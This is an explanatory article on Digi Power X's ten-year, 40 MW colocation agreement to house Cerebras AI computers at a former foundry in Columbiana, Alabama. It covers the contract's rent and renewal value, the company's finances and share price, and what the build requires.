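# The Digi Power X–Cerebras data center agreement in Columbiana, Alabama

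## Digi Power X, Cerebras and the Columbiana site

Under the Digi Power X–Cerebras agreement, Digi Power X, a small data center company that began as a bitcoin miner, will house 40 megawatts (MW) of AI computers in Columbiana, Alabama, for the chip maker Cerebras Systems. The two companies signed the contract on May 4, 2026. Digi Power X (2026) announced it the next day and valued it at about $1.1 billion over the initial ten-year term, or up to $2.5 billion with renewals. The first 15 MW (Phase 1) are due on December 15, 2026, and the other 25 MW (Phase 2) by the end of March 2027. According to *Digi Power X (NASDAQ:DGXX) Issues Earnings Results* (Wallace, 2026), those dates were unchanged as of November 13, and the first bills to Cerebras were expected in January.

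### Colocation, and why it sells by the megawatt

In colocation, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers. Digi Power X owns the land in Columbiana. The company says it has also built a substation there for Phase 1, and it has a power agreement with the local utility, Alabama Power. Cerebras will supply the computers.

Landlords of AI data centers charge by electrical power, rather than by floor area as office landlords do, because power runs out first. A cabinet of AI hardware takes up little floor but draws as much electricity as a street of houses, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the building has to remove. Rent rises with the megawatts because the costly parts of a data center (transformers, backup generators, batteries and cooling plant) have to grow with them.

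The megawatts in such a contract normally refer to IT load, also called critical load, which is the power available to the customer's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. The whole site draws more. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter, for instance, 40 MW of IT load requires 50 MW at the grid connection.

Core Scientific, a much larger company that has also moved from mining into AI, billed customers for 485 MW in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $215.4 million from colocation, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That is about $444,000 per megawatt for the quarter. The true rate is probably higher, since revenue rose nearly 60% from the previous quarter and some of the capacity was presumably not in service for the full three months.

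Colocation customers also pay for reliability, and Digi Power X has promised a building that meets Tier III standards. In a Tier III data center, any single power or cooling component can go out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. This requires spare equipment and more than one path for power and coolant. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, defines the tiers and certifies designs and finished buildings. In early 2025 the company's chief executive, Michel Amar, spoke of a "Tier III-certified" facility at Columbiana, but the May 2026 announcement refers only to Tier III standards. The later promise is weaker because a builder can follow the standard without obtaining the certificate.

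Digi Power X has a second AI business, NeoCloudz, which operates partly on the same campus. It buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the Nvidia-made chips on which most AI runs, and rents them out as "bare metal", meaning that the customer gets whole physical machines. Digi Power X pays for the chips, has to find users for them, and bears the loss if newer chips make them obsolete. With colocation, the customer, in this case Cerebras, takes on those risks, and Digi Power X keeps the power and cooling running.

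NeoCloudz is still small. Columbiana produced the company's first GPU rental revenue, $1.1 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Digi Power X (DGX) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Wallace put the third-quarter figure at $2.46 million. The company has since launched another service, Token Factory. Management projects margins of 85% to 90% for it, but there are no results yet to compare with that projection.

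### From Digihost to Digi Power X

Digi Power X was called Digihost Technology until 2025, and it mined bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to the bitcoin ledger and collects new coins. Since anyone can buy the machines, whether a miner makes money depends largely on what it pays for electricity. In mid-2022, when Amar already ran the company, Digihost (2022) reported about 650 petahashes (650 quadrillion guesses) per second, including its joint ventures.

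By February 2025, Digi Power X had about 100 MW of operating capacity at three sites in New York and Alabama, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. One was a 60 MW gas-fired power plant in North Tonawanda, New York, where the company also hopes to install small nuclear reactors in 2031. The company planned another 200 MW in North Carolina.

The company now says it has about 400 MW of "secured power" across the three states. Quartr's *Digi Power X (DGX) Q3 2024 earnings summary* lists plans to bring Columbiana up to 55 MW and to double North Tonawanda to 120 MW, subject to regulators' approval, and to develop the 200 MW in North Carolina after Alabama. These targets total 375 MW. Most of the 400 MW therefore appears to be power the company has rights to or hopes to use, rather than power already supplying computers.

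Digihost began its move into AI in February 2025, when it set up a subsidiary, US Data Centers, Inc., to build facilities for AI and other heavy computing. Columbiana was to be its first project. Many other miners were making the same move, including Hive, Northern Data, Applied Digital, Iris Energy, Mawson and Crusoe, according to Data Center Dynamics, which explained that AI companies were short of capacity and miners held large amounts of cheap power. The company stopped mining in Alabama in 2025, and had renamed itself Digi Power X by the time it reported its third-quarter results that autumn. In that report, it said it expected a first cluster of Nvidia B200 GPUs to be fully running by the first quarter of 2026. It also planned to start installing its ARMS 200, a factory-built data center module of about 1 MW, in January.

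A mining site provides only part of what an AI data center needs. The land, the grid connection and the relationship with the utility carry over, and these can take years to get. But a miner can switch off its machines for an afternoon and lose only the coins it would have mined in that time, so mining sites rarely have the backup power and duplicate cooling that Tier III requires. Digi Power X had sold colocation before the Cerebras agreement, but the colocation revenue in its accounts was tied to the old mining business. The company had not yet run a large AI site for a demanding tenant.

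Digi Power X was also very small for a company signing a billion-dollar contract. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $6.8 million. Spread evenly over ten years, the contract's $1.1 billion comes to $110 million a year, about four times the company's annualized revenue at the time. At the close of Canadian trading on the day of the announcement, Digi Power X had a market value of about C$485 million, well under half the contract's headline value.

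Digi Power X's revenue rose from $6.6 million in the second quarter to $12.25 million in the third. More than half of the second-quarter revenue came from the old mining and hosting business, and most of the rest came from selling energy. In the third quarter, AI supplied 46% of revenue, while Bitcoin's share was 27%, down from 63% a year earlier. Revenue did not yet include any rent billed to Cerebras.

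### Cerebras and its wafer-sized chips

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, about 30 centimeters across, and normally cut each wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras instead trims the wafer to a square and runs it as a single processor. A surface that large is almost certain to have a few flaws, which would ruin an ordinary chip design, so Cerebras includes spare processing cores and wiring that routes around defective cores.

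A GPU, by contrast, is a chip cut from a wafer to the size of a large postage stamp, and most of its data sits in separate memory chips beside it. To train or run a big AI model, engineers link many GPUs with cables and switches, and moving data between them takes a lot of time and energy. When the chip is a whole wafer, much of that data traffic stays on the chip.

The difference is clearest in inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, the processor has to read through the model's stored numbers again, so memory speed often determines how fast the model answers. Cerebras puts memory on the wafer, right next to the cores, and can produce answers very quickly. But a wafer holds far less data than the memory chips around a group of GPUs, so a large model needs several wafers.

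*Cerebras*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, lists the company's Wafer-Scale Engine-3 as the world's largest and fastest AI processor. It is the largest, but whether it is the fastest depends on the job, because a GPU system that answers each user more slowly may still serve more users for the same money.

The processor goes into a computer called the CS-3. Cerebras sells these computers to buyers, who have to find somewhere to put them. It also keeps some and charges customers to use them over the internet. Cerebras can only sell as much of this cloud service as its powered, cooled space can support, however many chips it can get made.

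Cerebras has been looking for data center space in several places at once. In March 2026, two months before the Columbiana deal, it said it would be a tenant at a 300 MW Bell Canada facility in Saskatchewan, and it was also planning a data center in Manitoba, according to news items on Baxtel. At 40 MW, the Columbiana site is modest by industry standards, and it matters far more to Digi Power X, the landlord, than to Cerebras.

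### The property at Columbiana

Columbiana is the seat of Shelby County, south of Birmingham. The campus, at 130 Industrial Parkway, came with about 160,000 square feet of office and industrial warehouse space. It is very probably the town's old iron foundry, since Digihost bought it from Grede II, LLC, and Grede, a Michigan-based castings maker, had shut its Columbiana foundry two years before the sale.

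That foundry made castings for commercial vehicles. Grede had owned it since 1984 through a predecessor, Citation Corporation, according to the Shelby County Reporter's *100-plus workers to lose jobs as Columbiana foundry closes* (2020). The newspaper inferred the "100-plus" figure from the size of employer that must legally give notice of a closure. The notice itself listed 94 workers and a shutdown date of August 10, 2020, according to Foundry Management & Technology's *Grede to Close Alabama Iron Foundry* (2020). Grede blamed market conditions, including the pandemic.

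Digihost completed its purchase in June 2022. It paid $1.5 million in cash and agreed to pay the rest of the $2.75 million price in 25 monthly installments of $50,000. Amar praised the site's existing infrastructure, and the company expected to pay less for electricity from Alabama Power than it was paying elsewhere. It planned to fill the site with bitcoin mining machines, some moved from its other sites.

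The plans for the property have changed several times since then:

| Announced | Plan for Columbiana | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | 28 MW of bitcoin mining by the end of September 2022, 55 MW by the end of March 2023 | 22 MW in late 2024 |
| Late 2024 | Expansion from 22 MW to 55 MW | Conversion plan for AI within months |
| February 2025 | 22 MW of AI capacity in the second quarter of 2026, 33 MW more around the first quarter of 2027 | $1.1 million of GPU rental in the second quarter of 2026, and no colocation phase yet open |
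| May 2026 | 15 MW for Cerebras on December 15, 2026, 25 MW more by the end of March 2027 | Phase 1 date unchanged as of November 13, 2026 |

Digi Power X's management has a poor record of meeting its targets for the Columbiana site. More than a year and a half after the site was supposed to reach 55 MW, it had not reached even the 28 MW planned for the autumn of 2022. Slowing down may have been sensible, because the price of bitcoin fell by more than half during 2022 and no customer was waiting for the capacity. The company now has a signed tenant, which gives it a much stronger incentive to build on time, but the missed targets are still relevant to judging whether it will meet the December date.

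The Cerebras project developed directly from the February 2025 plan. Digihost estimated that the first 22 MW would cost $176 million and the other 33 MW would cost $264 million, or $8 million per megawatt in each phase. It expected to borrow most of the $440 million against future revenue. The Cerebras agreement kept the two phases and roughly the same finish date, but cut the first phase to 15 MW and delayed it by at least five and a half months.

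Digi Power X calls the Cerebras facility purpose-built and "designed from the ground up". Baxtel describes it as a retrofit of the old industrial complex using ARMS 200 modules. These descriptions can both be true, since the modules are new even if the buildings around them are not.

It is unclear how much capacity the campus has beyond Cerebras. Baxtel expects the remainder to go to further colocation and to NeoCloudz. Subtracting Cerebras's 40 MW from the site's 55 MW leaves 15 MW, but the usable amount may be smaller. The 40 MW is IT load, while the 55 MW figure dates from the mining plans, and miners usually quote the power a site draws from the grid. If the 55 MW is grid power, cooling and losses for Cerebras's machines will use much of the difference, and any large expansion would need more power from the utility.

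## What the agreement commits each company to, and what it is worth

Digi Power X attached a redacted copy of the contract to its 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules let a company redact parts of a contract that are not material to investors and that it treats as private. The contract's full title is the Data Center Colocation and Master Services Agreement. A master services agreement sets general terms that the two sides do not have to renegotiate for each new piece of work.

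### The license, the two phases and the term

Cerebras gets an exclusive license to the space, so Digi Power X cannot put another customer in it. A license usually gives the customer less protection than a lease, which gives a tenant an interest in the property itself. That interest generally survives a sale of the building and has special protection if the landlord goes bankrupt, while a licensee mainly has a claim for breach of contract. But courts look at the substance of a deal as well as its label, and might treat ten years of exclusive use as a lease. The distinction would matter most if Digi Power X ran into financial trouble.

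Digi Power X has to build the facility in two phases and run it. In its May announcement, the company said that Cerebras would have guaranteed capacity "from the first day of service", and that it expected revenue to begin in late 2026 and reach its full level once both phases were open. Cerebras therefore appears to owe rent on each phase only once that phase is ready for service, so it would pay for Phase 1 while Phase 2 was still under construction.

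The ten-year term runs from the start of the later phase. If both phases open on schedule, it will end around the end of March 2037, and Cerebras will have paid for Phase 1 for about ten years and three and a half months. If Phase 2 opens late, the term will end later and Cerebras will pay for Phase 1 for longer. A delay to Phase 2 would postpone Digi Power X's income from that phase but not necessarily reduce the total, as long as the delay did not give Cerebras a right to cancel.

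### The rent

The May announcement gave a ten-year total but no monthly rent. The rent can be worked out from the third-quarter results, in which Digi Power X (2026) put the contract value of Phase 1 at about $402 million over the initial term and the value of both phases at up to about $1.07 billion, which leaves up to about $670 million for Phase 2.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
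| IT load | 15 MW | 25 MW | 40 MW |
| Contract value over ten years | $402 million | $668 million | $1.07 billion |
| Average per year | $40 million | $67 million | $107 million |
| Average per month | $3.4 million | $5.6 million | $8.9 million |
| Average per kilowatt per month | $223 | $223 | $223 |

The rent per kilowatt is the same in both phases, and $1.07 billion rounds to the $1.1 billion announced in May. The November figures are therefore almost certainly more precise numbers for the same contract, rather than the result of a price cut.

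These totals seem to leave out the extra months of Phase 1. Phase 1 has 37.5% of the megawatts and 37.6% of the money, so the company must be counting about the same number of months for each phase. Three and a half more months of Phase 1 would add about $12 million, which is too little to change the headline figure.

The rent of $223 per kilowatt a month is about 50% higher than the $148 implied by Core Scientific's third-quarter colocation revenue, although the $148 probably understates what Core Scientific charges. The comparison also depends on who pays for electricity. In large colocation deals, the customer usually pays for it on top of the rent, at or near cost. The May announcement does not specify whether Cerebras does so, or whether the $1.1 billion includes any electricity.

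Whether the rent includes electricity makes a large difference to what Digi Power X keeps. One kilowatt of IT load running constantly uses 730 kilowatt-hours in an average month, or about 910 if cooling and losses add a quarter. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $55 a month, or about a quarter of the rent for that kilowatt. Across 40 MW, the cost is about $26 million a year. If the rent had to cover this, Digi Power X would also lose money whenever Alabama Power raised its prices, unless the contract let it raise the rent to match.

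The $223 is an average, and the actual rent may start lower and rise. For example, a rent that started at about $194 and rose 3% a year, reaching about $254 in the tenth year, would produce the same total. Digi Power X would then collect about $93 million in the first full year of both phases, instead of $107 million. Its reported revenue might be the same either way, because US accounting rules generally require landlords to spread fixed rent increases evenly over a lease.

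Cerebras would be by far Digi Power X's largest customer. In August, management forecast that contracted revenue would reach a run-rate of $140 million during 2027, according to Quartr. A run-rate is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Cerebras's $107 million would be about three quarters of the $140 million. The other $33 million would presumably come mostly from GPU rental, though it could include Cerebras's reimbursements for electricity.

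Actual revenue from Cerebras in 2027 will be lower than the run-rate because Phase 2 will be open for nine months at most. If both phases open on time and the rent stays level, it would be about $90 million. Management is targeting annualized revenue of $250 million to $300 million for the whole company by the third quarter of 2027. At least $110 million of that would have to come from business that was not under contract in August.

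### Renewal or expansion: the extra $1.4 billion

Digi Power X's May announcement described the rest of the $2.5 billion in two ways. It said the total was "inclusive of renewal terms", which suggests the same 40 MW for more years, but it also listed a "customer expansion option" worth an additional $1.4 billion, which suggests more megawatts. Both descriptions must refer to the same money, because the $1.4 billion and the other $1.1 billion add up to $2.5 billion.

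More megawatts would be hard to fit on the site. At the same rent, $1.4 billion over ten years would pay for about 52 MW, bringing Cerebras's total to about 92 MW of IT load. The 55 MW planned for Columbiana leaves at most 15 MW after Cerebras's share, and renting out that remainder would bring in about $400 million over ten years. A $1.4 billion expansion would need either much more power at Columbiana or space at another Digi Power X site, and the company mentioned neither in the announcement.

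A renewal fits much better. The table shows how much another ten years of the same 40 MW would add under different rent assumptions. The first ten years total $1.07 billion in every case.

| Rent in years 1–10 | Rent in years 11–20 | Added by renewal | Total over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Level | $1.07 billion | $2.14 billion |
| Level | Rises 3% a year | $1.26 billion | $2.33 billion |
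| Rises 3% a year | Rises 3% a year | $1.44 billion | $2.51 billion |

If the rent rises 3% a year from the beginning, the calculation matches both of the company's figures, $1.4 billion for the renewal and $2.5 billion in total. Annual increases of about that size are common in data center leases. The result is the same whether there is one ten-year renewal or two five-year renewals.

This is an inference from rounded numbers, and other terms could produce the same totals. For example, the rent could stay level for ten years and then jump 31%, to about $292 per kilowatt. But every plausible version involves renewal, and "expansion" was probably a loose term for a larger contract.

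The $1.4 billion is not committed, because Cerebras can choose whether to renew and would not have to decide until the mid-2030s. By then the building will be ten years old, and the computers inside will probably draw power and shed heat quite differently from today's. If the contract already fixes the renewal rent, Cerebras can renew if that rent is below the market price, and leave or negotiate a lower one if it is above. Digi Power X would then gain little from a rise in market rents but still be exposed to a fall.

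### How much of the contract is binding

Without the renewal, at most $1.07 billion of the $2.5 billion, or about 43%, is binding. Even that sum includes Phase 2. In November, Digi Power X gave the Phase 1 value as "approximately $402 million" but put "up to" before the combined figure for both phases.

The most likely reason is that Phase 2 still depended on financing. In May the company said it was paying for Phase 1 itself, but it did not say this about Phase 2. In October it announced a $200 million loan commitment to help finish the campus. Quartr's summary of the August results also lists financing as a condition for meeting the revenue targets, along with construction and how quickly customers start using the space.

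Phase 2 could depend on financing in two ways. The contract might allow Digi Power X to drop Phase 2 without penalty if it failed to raise the money. Or it might require the company to deliver Phase 2 and let it collect rent only once it had, in which case failing to raise the money would put it in breach. The words "up to" are compatible with both, but they do show that the company was less willing to count on the $668 million than on the $402 million.

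Farhath (2026), in *DGXX Stock Soars 27% Today*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the agreement gives Digi Power X stable revenue for at least ten years. That is true only if the termination clause doesn't let Cerebras leave early at little cost. Suppose, for illustration, that Cerebras could leave after five years by paying one more year's rent. Digi Power X could then count on only about $640 million of the $1.07 billion contract value.

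The May announcement does not mention termination rights, deposits, guarantees, or remedies for late delivery or outages. In it, Digi Power X warned investors about possible "changes to or modification of the Agreement in the future", construction problems and late equipment. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this one is not evidence that either side expects to renegotiate.

A deposit or guarantee protects the landlord if the customer stops paying. A deposit of three months' rent on both phases, for example, would be about $27 million. That would give Digi Power X some time to look for another tenant but cover only a small part of the cost of building the site. A guarantee from a financially stronger company, or a bank's promise to pay if Cerebras did not, could cover much more. Lenders care about this protection because they rely on Cerebras's rent for repayment.

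Late delivery would cost Digi Power X money even if the contract contained no penalty. The company would go without about $3.4 million in rent for each month that Phase 1 was late, and about $5.6 million for each month that Phase 2 was late. Customers often negotiate further remedies, such as rent credits for each day of delay and a right to cancel after a final deadline. A right to cancel would be much more serious for Digi Power X than rent credits, because the company could lose the whole contract over a delay of several months.

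After an outage, the customer usually gets a credit against its rent. Refunding only the rent for the lost hours would do little for Cerebras, because rent on the whole 40 MW is only about $12,000 an hour and its losses from idle computers and unhappy customers could be far larger. Colocation customers therefore commonly ask for credits that exceed the rent for the hours lost, and for a right to end the contract after repeated failures.

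### What the payments are worth when service starts

In the contract value, a dollar due in 2036 counts the same as a dollar due in 2027. To compare the contract with the cost of building the site, investors discount the later payments, because money received sooner can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, they divide each payment by 1.1 once for every year until it is due.

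Ten level payments of $107 million, one at the end of each year, are worth about $657 million at the start of service, using a 10% discount rate. If Cerebras pays monthly, they are worth about $687 million because the money arrives earlier. The discount rate matters more than the payment schedule. With yearly payments, the value is about $718 million at 8% and $605 million at 12%. A riskier contract calls for a higher rate, and both a small, untested landlord and a fast-growing customer add risk.

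If Digi Power X built only Phase 1 and Cerebras stayed for the full ten years, the contract would be worth about $247 million at a 10% discount rate. If both phases opened a year late, Digi Power X could still collect the full $1.07 billion, but the payments would be worth about $60 million less as of the original start date.

Discounting reduces the renewal's value much more, because its first payment is more than a decade away. If the rent rises 3% a year throughout and Cerebras is certain to renew, the extra $1.44 billion is worth about $333 million at the start of service. If the chance of renewal is 50%, it is worth about $167 million. These figures are all before construction costs, operating costs and interest on any loans.

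## How supporters and sceptics read the deal

Supporters and sceptics mostly accept the same contract value but disagree about how much of the money will reach Digi Power X's shareholders. The supporters include the company's management, the brokers that follow its shares and some financial journalists. No short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) appears to have published a report on the company, so the sceptics' case comes from market commentary and Digi Power X's own filings.

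### The case for the deal

In *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility*, Oladimeji (2026) reported that Michel Amar called the agreement "transformational" and an "anchor contract". The term comes from shopping malls, where the anchor tenant is a big store whose rent supports the mortgage and whose presence draws in smaller shops. Cerebras's rent should arrive every month for ten years, which Digi Power X calls "long-term revenue visibility", whereas a bitcoin miner's income changes every day with bitcoin's price.

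According to Wallace, management described the contract on the November results call as take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes its fees whether or not it uses the capacity. This protects the rent if Cerebras draws less power than planned, a risk supporters raised in May, but not if Cerebras runs out of money or Digi Power X fails to deliver the space. Digi Power X also received a $12 million non-refundable contribution in the third quarter from a tenant, presumably Cerebras. If so, Cerebras would have something to lose by walking away, but the sum is less than four months' rent on Phase 1.

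Supporters also like the deal because Cerebras brings its own computers. By mid-2026, Digi Power X had invested $30 million in GPUs and had 0.6 MW of AI computing running, assuming the 0.6 listed without a unit in Equibles' *DGXX · Digi Power X Inc* (2026) is in megawatts. That is $50 million per megawatt, compared with the $8 million per megawatt that the company estimated in 2025 for the Columbiana conversion. The $50 million is probably too high, since some of the money may have gone on machines that were not yet running. But even at half that rate, filling 40 MW with GPUs would cost $1 billion, several times the company's market value.

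On the day of the announcement, Khan (2026) argued in *Penny stock DGXX is soaring* that owning the land and having finalized grid connections removes two of the usual bottlenecks in building a data center. Khan also expected a working campus to serve as a proof of concept that could attract hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest data centers. The argument about land and power is good, because a competitor without a grid connection could wait years for one. However, Khan was wrong that Digi Power X's revenue rose significantly in 2025. It fell 7.6%, to $34.2 million, according to Stock Analysis' *Digi Power X Inc. (DGXX)*.

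Some evidence suggests the contract has helped Digi Power X with lenders. The company had hired Goldman Sachs by August to help it borrow, and it announced the $200 million loan commitment in October. The evidence that the contract has helped attract more tenants is weaker. In November, management still listed more customers among its growth plan's needs.

The brokers' analysts are favorable too. Brian Kinstlinger of Alliance Global raised his price target from $10 to $12 in May and cut it to $9 around the time of the August results, but kept a Buy rating throughout. Jones, another broker, began coverage in the autumn with a Buy rating and an $8 target. Google Finance's *Digi Power X Inc* also lists a Buy rating and a $5 target from Kevin Dede of H.C. Wainwright, but these date from April 2 and so don't reflect the Cerebras deal. Brokers of this kind often earn fees from selling small companies'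 new shares, which is a reason to give their ratings less weight than an independent opinion.

Management has bought shares as well. Alec Amar, the company's president, bought 10,000 in August at $3.86 each ($38,600), and Michel Amar bought 20,000 in October at $2.76 each ($55,200). The purchases are a friendly gesture but weak evidence of confidence, since each man already owned more than a million shares and increased his holding by about 1%.

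### Management's revenue goals

In May, Digi Power X set a 2027 revenue goal of $250 million to $300 million, seven to nine times its 2025 revenue. It also set targets for several years on its results call that month, but 2027 is the first year in which rent from Cerebras would add much revenue. Equibles lists the parts of the 2027 goal. The table's figure for other tenants is management's total for AI colocation, up to $200 million, minus its figure for Cerebras.

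| Source of revenue | Management's goal for 2027 | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras | $80–100 million | Both phases opening roughly on time |
| Other AI colocation tenants | Up to $100–120 million | New customers and space for them |
| GPU rental | Up to $100 million a year by the end of 2027 | Buying more GPUs and finding users |
| Energy sales | $12 million | Existing business |
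| Total | $250–300 million | |

The Cerebras figure is realistic if both phases open on time, because about $90 million of rent would then be due in 2027, in the middle of management's range.

The total is much more ambitious, because reaching it would require at least one more colocation tenant. If Cerebras pays $100 million, energy brings in $12 million, and GPU rental runs at its year-end pace of $100 million from January 1, the total is still only $212 million.

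Management has since weakened the goal. In May it was aiming for revenue of $250 million to $300 million in 2027 as a whole, but in August it was aiming for an annualized run-rate in that same range by the third quarter of 2027. If the run-rate started 2027 at its recent level of $49 million, rose in a straight line to the target at the end of September, and then held steady, revenue for the year would be about $175 million to $205 million.

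By November, according to Wallace, management said current operations and the Columbiana contract supported only about $143 million of the run-rate. That figure is probably the Cerebras rent of $107 million a year plus $36 million in other revenue, which is the company's third-quarter revenue excluding bitcoin, annualized. The remaining $107 million to $157 million depends on more customers and capacity. Much of that capacity does not exist yet, and management's plan to build it in 2027 would cost about $350 million, more than the company's market value.

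### The case against it

The simplest objection is that the $1.1 billion is revenue, not profit. At $8 million per megawatt, 40 MW would cost $320 million to build, and Digi Power X also has to staff and maintain the site and pay interest on any debt. The deal could still earn a good return, but the revenue figure alone isn't enough to estimate it.

The company's losses also support the sceptics' case. It lost about $36 million in the year to June 2026, on revenue of $31.4 million. Management prefers to cite adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, with some further costs also excluded. On that measure the company made $3.3 million in the second quarter. Google Finance shows a loss of $10.95 million for the same quarter before those further costs are excluded, so the profit depends entirely on excluding them. Leaving out depreciation is also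 generous to a business whose main expense is equipment that wears out or goes out of date.

Digi Power X's revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its adjusted EBITDA fell to $0.6 million. Its net income of $1 million owed much to gains in the value of its digital currency and to changes in the value of warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. Cerebras was not yet paying rent, so these results do not show how the colocation business would perform, but they do show that growth in the company's other AI business has not yet produced much profit.

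Sceptics also doubt that such a small company, with no record of running a large AI site, can deliver this project. Google Finance lists 17 employees. Developers normally hire contractors to build data centers, so the small headcount matters less than it seems to, but a team of that size has little spare capacity if the contractors fall behind.

Simply Wall St's *Digi Power X (DGXX) Stock Slides As AI Buildout Hinges On Funding* (2026), written after the August results, set out the bear case that the company "overbuilds ahead of demand and needs constant external funding". The charge of overbuilding fits the GPU business and the plans for later sites better than it fits the Cerebras space, which has a customer for every megawatt. The concern about funding applies directly to Columbiana, where a delay would tie up a lot of capital with no rent coming in. In support of the bull case, Simply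 Wall St noted that the company had about $150 million in cash and no long-term debt, and that management said the equipment with the longest delivery times was on site or on its way.

Much of that cash came from selling new shares, and one complaint is that funding the expansion this way has already diluted shareholders. Digi Power X had 69.5 million shares when it announced the deal and about 102 million by October. Someone who owned 1% of the company in May and bought no more would have owned about 0.7% five months later. Dilution can also make results look better than they are. In the second quarter, the net loss grew 38% from a year earlier, but the loss per share shrank from $0.28 to $0.17 because it was spread over more than twice as many shares.

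In October 2025, before the Cerebras deal, Seeking Alpha's *Digi Power X* (2025) rated the stock a hold, citing frequent share issuance and unproven financials. The deal partly addresses the concern about financials by giving the company a customer, but it also requires more money, which makes the concern about share issuance more pressing. Selling shares does not in itself make existing holders poorer, since the company receives cash for them. Holders lose if the company sells shares too cheaply or earns too little on what it builds.

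Other negative opinions carry less weight. Weiss Ratings' *Digi Power X Inc. DGXX* gives the stock a D, and Equibles rated it a Sell in October. Both ratings combine financial measures with past price movements, so a falling price tends to lower them whatever its cause. Short sellers were not betting heavily against the company. By early October they had sold about 6.2 million borrowed shares, 6.1% of those available for public trading. That was about 10% more than a month earlier, but they could have bought all of them back in little more than two days of normal trading.

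### What the share price can show

Digi Power X's Canadian shares rose 38.9% on May 5, according to Particle.news' *Digi Power X Signs $1.1 Billion, 10-Year Cerebras Deal*. They closed at C$6.98, up from about C$5.02 the day before. The rise added about C$136 million, or roughly US$100 million, to the company's market value, less than a tenth of the $1.1 billion contract value. That increase roughly measures what investors thought the deal was worth to shareholders after allowing for costs, delay and the chance of failure, although some may have expected a deal and bought earlier.

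Digi Power X's shares kept rising as Cerebras prepared to go public later in May. *Digi Power X as Cerebras IPO proxy*, a post on the investors' network Getquin, argued that traders might use Digi Power X as a stand-in for Cerebras, but noted that the company was not a known Cerebras shareholder. The US shares closed at $7.56 on May 20, according to Stock Analysis' *Digi Power X Stock Forecast* (2026), and probably reached their twelve-month high of $9.20 around that time. Some of this gain must have come from enthusiasm for Cerebras. The rent Digi Power X receives does not rise with Cerebras's share price, though a richer tenant is more likely to pay it.

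Most of the gain was gone by early July, when the shares closed at $4.60, as Equibles' *Digi Power X Inc* shows. Good news from the company did not stop the decline:

| Date | News | US share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 7 | Construction on schedule | Opened lower |
| August 14 | First GPU revenue, new goals for 2027 | Down about 4% to $3.97 |
| October 13 | $200 million loan commitment | $3.17 on October 9, about $2.76 on October 14 |
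| November 13 | Revenue up 85% from the previous quarter | Up slightly to $2.27, then $1.85 later in the month |

The August closing price was already near the pre-deal price. By November 21, the Canadian shares had fallen to C$2.68, according to *Digi Power X Inc (DGX)* (2026), 47% below their pre-deal price. The company's total market value, about C$302 million, was only about 14% below its pre-deal level because there were many more shares. That 14% fall understates how much less investors valued the business, since the total includes whatever remains of the cash from the new shares.

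Quiver Quantitative's *Digi Power X (DGXX) slides as traders weigh potential dilution* attributed a 7.2% drop in the company's stock to worries about an at-the-market program, under which the company could gradually sell up to $175 million of new shares at the market price. That is plausible, but the stock has been so volatile over the past year that a daily move of about 7% is ordinary, and the drop may not have had any particular cause. The stock's fall over several months is more informative. The wider market was rising for much of that time, so investors had probably become more doubtful about Digi Power X or companies like it.

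They may be wrong, and the share price isn't direct evidence of whether the cooling works or the transformers have arrived. But a low price does affect the project, because it makes the dilution that sceptics fear more likely. To raise $50 million, Digi Power X would have to sell about 6.6 million shares at $7.56 each, or 27 million at $1.85.

### Delivery, funding and the tenant

Supporters and sceptics disagree on three questions. The most urgent is whether Digi Power X can have Phase 1 ready for service in December and Phase 2 in March, because Cerebras appears to owe no rent on a phase until it is ready. The second is whether the company can raise the money to finish the campus without giving up too much of the return to lenders and new shareholders. If the campus opens, the contract's value will depend on the third question, whether Cerebras will still need the space, and be able to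 pay for it, well into the 2030s.

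## Whether the campus can be delivered on schedule

When Digi Power X signed the Cerebras agreement, it had 32 weeks to build and test the 15 MW of Phase 1. On the company's November 2025 results call, Michel Amar said that putting up a hyperscale data center building takes "a couple of years". Digi Power X could attempt a much shorter schedule because it had already finished some of the slowest work, mainly the power supply.

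### What a phase needs before it is ready for service

Alabama Power supplies the site with electricity at high voltage. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage, switchgear (a set of industrial circuit breakers) divides the supply, and smaller transformers lower the voltage again. The power then goes through banks of batteries to the computers. If the grid fails, the batteries keep the computers running for a few minutes while backup generators start.

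At full load, Phase 1 will give off as much heat as 10,000 household space heaters. A processor the size of a dinner plate is hard to cool with air, so each Cerebras CS-3 circulates liquid behind its wafer and can pass the heat to the building's water loop. Digi Power X has to supply that loop, the pumps, and the outdoor equipment that cools the water. The pumps also need backup power, because computers packed this densely can overheat within minutes if the water stops. A CS-3 draws about 23 kW at peak, so 15 MW can support at most about 650 of them, and fewer once Cerebras adds ordinary servers and network equipment.

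The site also needs fiber-optic lines, preferably along two separate routes so that a single cut cannot disconnect it. In May, Digi Power X cited Columbiana's "proximity to major fiber corridors" as a reason for choosing the site, but the company still has to connect the site to them.

Testing comes last and usually takes weeks. Technicians start each machine separately and then run them all together. The customer's computers are not there yet, so the technicians connect load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the computers would. They cut the grid supply to check that the batteries, generators and cooling respond correctly. At a Tier III site, they should also switch off components one at a time under full load. Late equipment leaves less time for these tests, and a builder in a hurry may be tempted to shorten them.

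The company's announcements cover some of this work much better than the rest:

| Work | Reported status |
| --- | --- |
| Land | Owned |
| Substation | Complete for Phase 1 in May 2026 |
| Grid connection and agreement with Alabama Power | Complete in May 2026 |
| Equipment with long delivery times | Secured by June, on site or on its way for both phases by August |
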